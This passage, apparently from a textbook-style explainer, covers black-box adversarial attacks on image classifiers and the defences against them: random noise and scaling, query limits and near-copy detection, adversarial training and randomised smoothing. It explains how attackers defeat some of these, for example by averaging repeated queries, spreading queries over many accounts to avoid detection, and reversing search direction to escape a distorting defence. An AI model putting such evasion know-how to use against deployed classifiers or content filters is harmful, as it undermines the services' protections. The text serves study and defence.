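| Defence | Accuracy lost | Calibration error | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
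|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the image | 3.4 points | 4.5% | 88.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Noise on internal values | 0.6 points | 2.7% | 84.9% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Noise on the scores | 0.4 points | 2.6% | 87.4% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 4.0% | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 4.5% | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

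Random scaling gave the best protection without losing any accuracy, but its confidence scores were less trustworthy than those of most other defences. It also has no effect on label-only attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge.

A score-based attacker can recover much of the lost information by repeating each query and averaging the answers. With 100 repetitions, Square Attack succeeded on about 73% of images for both ranges of m. Successful attacks averaged about 2,000 to 2,200 queries, compared with 115 on the undefended network.

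Averaging is a slow way to remove this kind of noise. When the multiplier m ranges from 0.5 to 10, the standard deviation of m is about half its mean. To tell a margin of 8 from one of 8.3, an attacker who averages needs roughly 390 queries at each point to reduce the typical error to the size of the difference. An attacker who knows the range needs only about 36 queries at each point, because they can use the largest answer, which quickly approaches 10 times the true margin.

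With three or more classes, the attacker may not need to repeat queries. The difference of logits ratio, one of the losses in AutoAttack, does not depend on m and is zero exactly on the boundary. The service that Dashtbani and colleagues defended returned all the scaled scores, so an attacker could calculate this ratio from each answer and use it in place of the margin. Their adaptive attack averaged repeated queries instead, so the success rates above probably overstate the protection. A service that returned rounded probabilities would be somewhat safer, because when m is large, every probability except the highest rounds to zero.

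An earlier defence from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, distorts the scores without randomness. As an attack makes progress, the scores follow a wave instead of falling steadily, so the attacker gets stuck in a false minimum. The defence slightly reduced the calibration error, to 2.2%, and cut Square Attack's success rate on the ResNet-18 to 45.8%. Dashtbani and colleagues then changed the attack to reverse direction after ten failed steps in a row, which carries it over the false peaks. The modified attack's success rate rose to 81.4%, with an average of 2,946 queries per success.

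### Randomising the answers

Noise added to the image or inside the network can change the label as well as the scores, so it also disrupts label-only attacks, but it changes some of the answers honest users get too. Against score-based attackers, this noise was less effective than random scaling in the same tests. When each query was repeated 25 times, Square Attack succeeded on 95% to 97% of images despite noise on the image.

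Label-only attacks are more fragile. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) tested HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, on an MNIST classifier that returned random wrong labels for some queries. The attack's median perturbation became almost four times as long with 5% wrong labels and six times as long with 10%. Binary search is one weak point, because a wrong label sends the search into the half of the interval that doesn't contain the boundary. If a search takes 18 queries and 5% of answers are wrong, about 60% of searches contain at least one error, although errors near the end do little harm.

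Querying each point three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. In the PopSkipJump paper's tests, this almost restored the attack, but it uses as many queries on easy points as on difficult ones. PopSkipJump, the paper's modified attack, adapts the number of queries to the noise. It replaces binary search with a running estimate of where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are near it, and always queries the point that should improve this estimate most. The search ends when another query would save less than one query in the next part of the attack, which estimates the boundary's normal vector.

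The price of noise in that part follows from the cosine formula for label-only attacks. Suppose there are two classes and each answer is wrong with probability ν. A correct answer adds to the estimate along the normal vector and a wrong one subtracts the same amount, so the average contribution shrinks by a factor of (1 − ν) − ν = 1 − 2ν. To reach the same cosine, the attacker needs

1 / (1 − 2ν)²

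times as many queries. This is 1.2 times as many for 5% wrong answers, 4 times for 25% and 100 times for 45%. A defender who wanted to make the estimate 100 times as expensive in this way would have to give honest users the wrong label almost half the time.

Noise on the image is a better bargain for the defender, because it changes labels mainly near the boundary, where the attacker works and most honest inputs are not. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel value and the attacker tests the boundary with steps of length δ. The noise typically moves the image σ along the normal vector, while the attacker's own step moves it only δ/√d. If the boundary is flat, the number of queries grows by a factor of

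1 + σ²d/δ².

HopSkipJump uses extremely short test steps of length D/d, where D is the distance from the original to the boundary point. For a CIFAR-10 image with D = 0.56 and σ = 0.02, the factor is about 37 million. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that much longer steps work just as well on ordinary networks, and chose a length of D√d/100, which lowers the factor to about 14.

With this change, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as short as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without noise. This held for noise added to the image, random cropping and randomly switching off parts of the network. Researchers had proposed several of these as defences. At the highest noise levels, an attack could take a million queries per image, which would have cost $2,400 at Clarifai's 2018 price. Randomness can therefore make an attack too expensive for some attackers, but it doesn't move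 the boundary.

### Limiting and watching queries

A defender can cap the number of queries per customer or charge more for them. The cap would have to be very low to stop the best attacks. DPAttack succeeded on 55% of ImageNet photographs within 50 queries, far fewer than an honest customer sends to sort a photo collection. Tightening the limit may not help much even when a defence has already slowed the attack. On the ResNet-18 with noise on the image, Dashtbani and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 10,000 queries to 1,000 lowered Square Attack's success rate only from 73.6% to 65.4%. Attackers can also open more accounts. The entropy bound shows that any attacker would need many queries against some classifiers, but nobody has shown that ordinary image networks are among them.

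A defender can look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. HopSkipJump sends thousands of copies of one picture that differ by less than a brightness level, which hardly any honest user does. A detector can store a short fingerprint of each recent query, compare new queries with the stored ones and flag an account that sends too many near-copies. The service has to keep these records for all its users, and some honest users also send near-copies, such as successive frames of a video. A stricter detector misses fewer attacks but blocks some of these honest users.

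Attackers can try to evade detection by spreading their queries over several accounts or by making the queries less alike, which usually means learning less from each one. Detection works best against attacks that take many queries per image. There is little evidence to detect when an attack needs only a few dozen queries, and none when the adversarial example comes from a surrogate.

### When only some queries raise an alarm

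The difficulty of an attack also depends on which answers the attacker gets. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of the social network X, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden pictures. An account can post up to 2,400 times a day, but X suspends it after about 5 to 10 violations. In ordinary label-only attacks, about half of the queries fall on each side of the boundary, so with a limit of ten violations the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts.

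Let c be the cost of a query that raises the alarm, relative to one that does not. The total cost of an attack is then

c × (queries that raise the alarm) + (all other queries).

Most research sets c to 1 and counts all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr had earlier developed "stealthy" attacks that count only the alarms, as if c were infinite. These attacks can send about a million harmless-looking queries for every 100 that raise the alarm. On X, the 100 alarms would use up 10 accounts, but the posting limit means the million other posts would take one account about 400 days, or 400 more accounts about a day. Minimizing alarms can therefore take more time or more accounts than raising a few extra ones.

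Salmani and colleagues adapted four existing attacks to any value of c. The adapted attacks make more of their queries on the side that raises no alarm, and weight the answers to correct for the imbalance. With c at 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, this reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation on one ImageNet network from 23.7 to 12.3. With c at 2 and a total cost of 10,000, the median fell only from 2.24 to 2.13.

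These figures are also encouraging for defenders. Even the improved attack found much larger perturbations when alarms carried a high penalty, although its budget was 25 times as large. But this protection works only when the attacker's original input belongs to a class that the defender wants to catch. A service that names dog breeds, for example, has no reason to raise an alarm at any particular label.

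### Moving the boundary with adversarial training

Secrecy no longer matters if no adversarial example exists within ε. Adversarial training tries to bring this about by looking for the weights w that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(w; x + δ, y), with no component of δ above ε.

In practice, the developer looks for the maximum by running an attack, PGD, on each batch of images with the current weights. Ordinary training then handles the minimum by updating the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The process repeats with new adversarial examples because the old ones may no longer work. Over time this pushes the boundary away from the training images and, if training goes well, away from new images too.

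Each PGD step takes another forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training. Developers often use fewer steps on large datasets. The four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, were trained with three-step PGD and ε = 4/255. Even faster methods exist, but they can fail suddenly when the network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it failed in none of four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.5% on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-18.

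The best networks use far more computing power and data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million pictures from a diffusion model. When they tested a smaller transformer against a 40-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 56.9% after training on real photographs alone and 73.8% when 90% of the training pictures were synthetic.

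The table gives the highest robust accuracies from Wu and colleagues and RobustBench, all measured with AutoAttack. It leaves out networks with the MeanSparse defence whose accuracy later fell under stronger attacks. Two of these had slightly higher AutoAttack accuracies than the vision transformers, with 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞.

| Dataset | Limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
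|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Vision transformer | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best RobustBench entry after the stronger attacks scores 73.7%, compared with 44.0% for the network from Mądry's group and zero for an ordinary network. The two MeanSparse figures in the table may be a few points too high. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ImageNet networks may exist elsewhere.

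An attacker with the weights can still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about one in five images. If AutoAttack has not missed any adversarial examples among the other images, those are harder to attack, whether the attacker uses weights, scores, labels or a surrogate.

Robust networks are less accurate for honest users. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same design. Their accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The best robust ImageNet network in the table is 12.2 points behind the best ordinary one. The gap seems to be shrinking, and the vision transformer by Wu and colleagues is less than 4 points behind the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

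### Does a flatter boundary help the attacker?

Adversarial training also tends to flatten the boundary. The normal vector is the same everywhere on a flat boundary, so an attacker can estimate it at one point and reuse it at another, and can take longer test steps without encountering curvature. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) tested whether this helps attackers by comparing an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

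DeepFool, which treats the boundary as flat at every step, found the shortest way across in fewer steps on the robust network than on the ordinary one. The median fell from four steps to two, and the maximum for any image fell from 15 to 4. But the average perturbation grew from 0.21 to 3.62, about 17 times as long.

Label-only attacks also produced longer perturbations on the robust network than on the ordinary one after the same number of queries, but the ratio was below 17 and grew with the number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less against attackers with little information. Part of this effect probably isn't due to flatness. By the √d law, a random direction crosses the ordinary network's boundary at a distance of about 0.21 × 388, or 81. Seventeen times that is about 1,400, but a picture of random noise is typically only about 160 away from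 a photograph. The first boundary point therefore cannot be 17 times as far away on the robust network, and the ratio can reach 17 only once the attack has come closer to the original image.

Better evidence that flatness matters comes from GeoDA, a label-only attack that assumes the boundary has little curvature. On the ordinary network, GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of about the same length, but on the robust network GeoDA's were much shorter. Flatness therefore makes the normal vector easier to estimate for an attacker who exploits it. The defender is still better off with the robust network, because even a perfect estimate is useless if the boundary lies outside the perturbation limit.

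### Randomised smoothing

An image may still have an adversarial example even if AutoAttack fails to find one. Cohen and colleagues proposed randomised smoothing in 2019 as a way to prove that an image has none, and it succeeds for some images. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs any chosen classifier on them, and returns the label that most of the copies get.

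Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and assigns A to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker then adds a perturbation δ of ℓ2 size r to x. To find how small the share of A can become for any classifier with the same p, we can consider the classifier that would suit the attacker best.

Moving from x to x + δ makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. The probability density of a noisy copy y changes by a factor of

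exp((2⟨y − x, δ⟩ − r²) / 2σ²),

which grows as y lies further in the direction of δ. The attacker does best if the classifier gives the label A to the copies that become rarest, which are the ones furthest back. Any other classifier with the same p would have to exchange some of those for copies that become more common, and A would keep a larger share. In the worst case, the original classifier's boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ.

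The noise along δ follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to lie behind the flat boundary, it must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker moves r towards it, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the share of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half, and the majority label stays A, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. When σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of size 0.4 would leave at least 77% of the noisy copies labeled A. In the two-class example with σ = 1, the classifier labels 94.5% of the noisy copies of (3, 1) as A, and the formula gives a radius of 1.6, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

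The formula resembles the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary from errors on noisy inputs. Here it guarantees a minimum distance to a boundary of any shape, but only for the smoothed classifier, not the original. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, σ and the whole method, because the certified region contains no adversarial examples.

Smoothing uses the same noise as the random defences that PopSkipJump overcame. A service that adds noise to the image once and returns the resulting label gives unreliable answers, and an attacker can find the majority label by repeating queries. With smoothing, the defender takes the majority vote, and the guarantee applies to that vote.

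The defender can only estimate p from a sample. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies A, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. Each certified answer takes 1,000 runs of the network instead of one. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the copies harder to classify, so p falls and honest users get more wrong answers.

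The guarantee is also weak under the ℓ∞ measure. Changing each of an image's d pixel values by s gives an ℓ2 size of s√d, so a radius of 0.58 covers all changes of up to 2.7 brightness levels in a CIFAR-10 picture, where the usual limit is 8. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the same radius covers only 0.4 of a level. Covering the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 with p at 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
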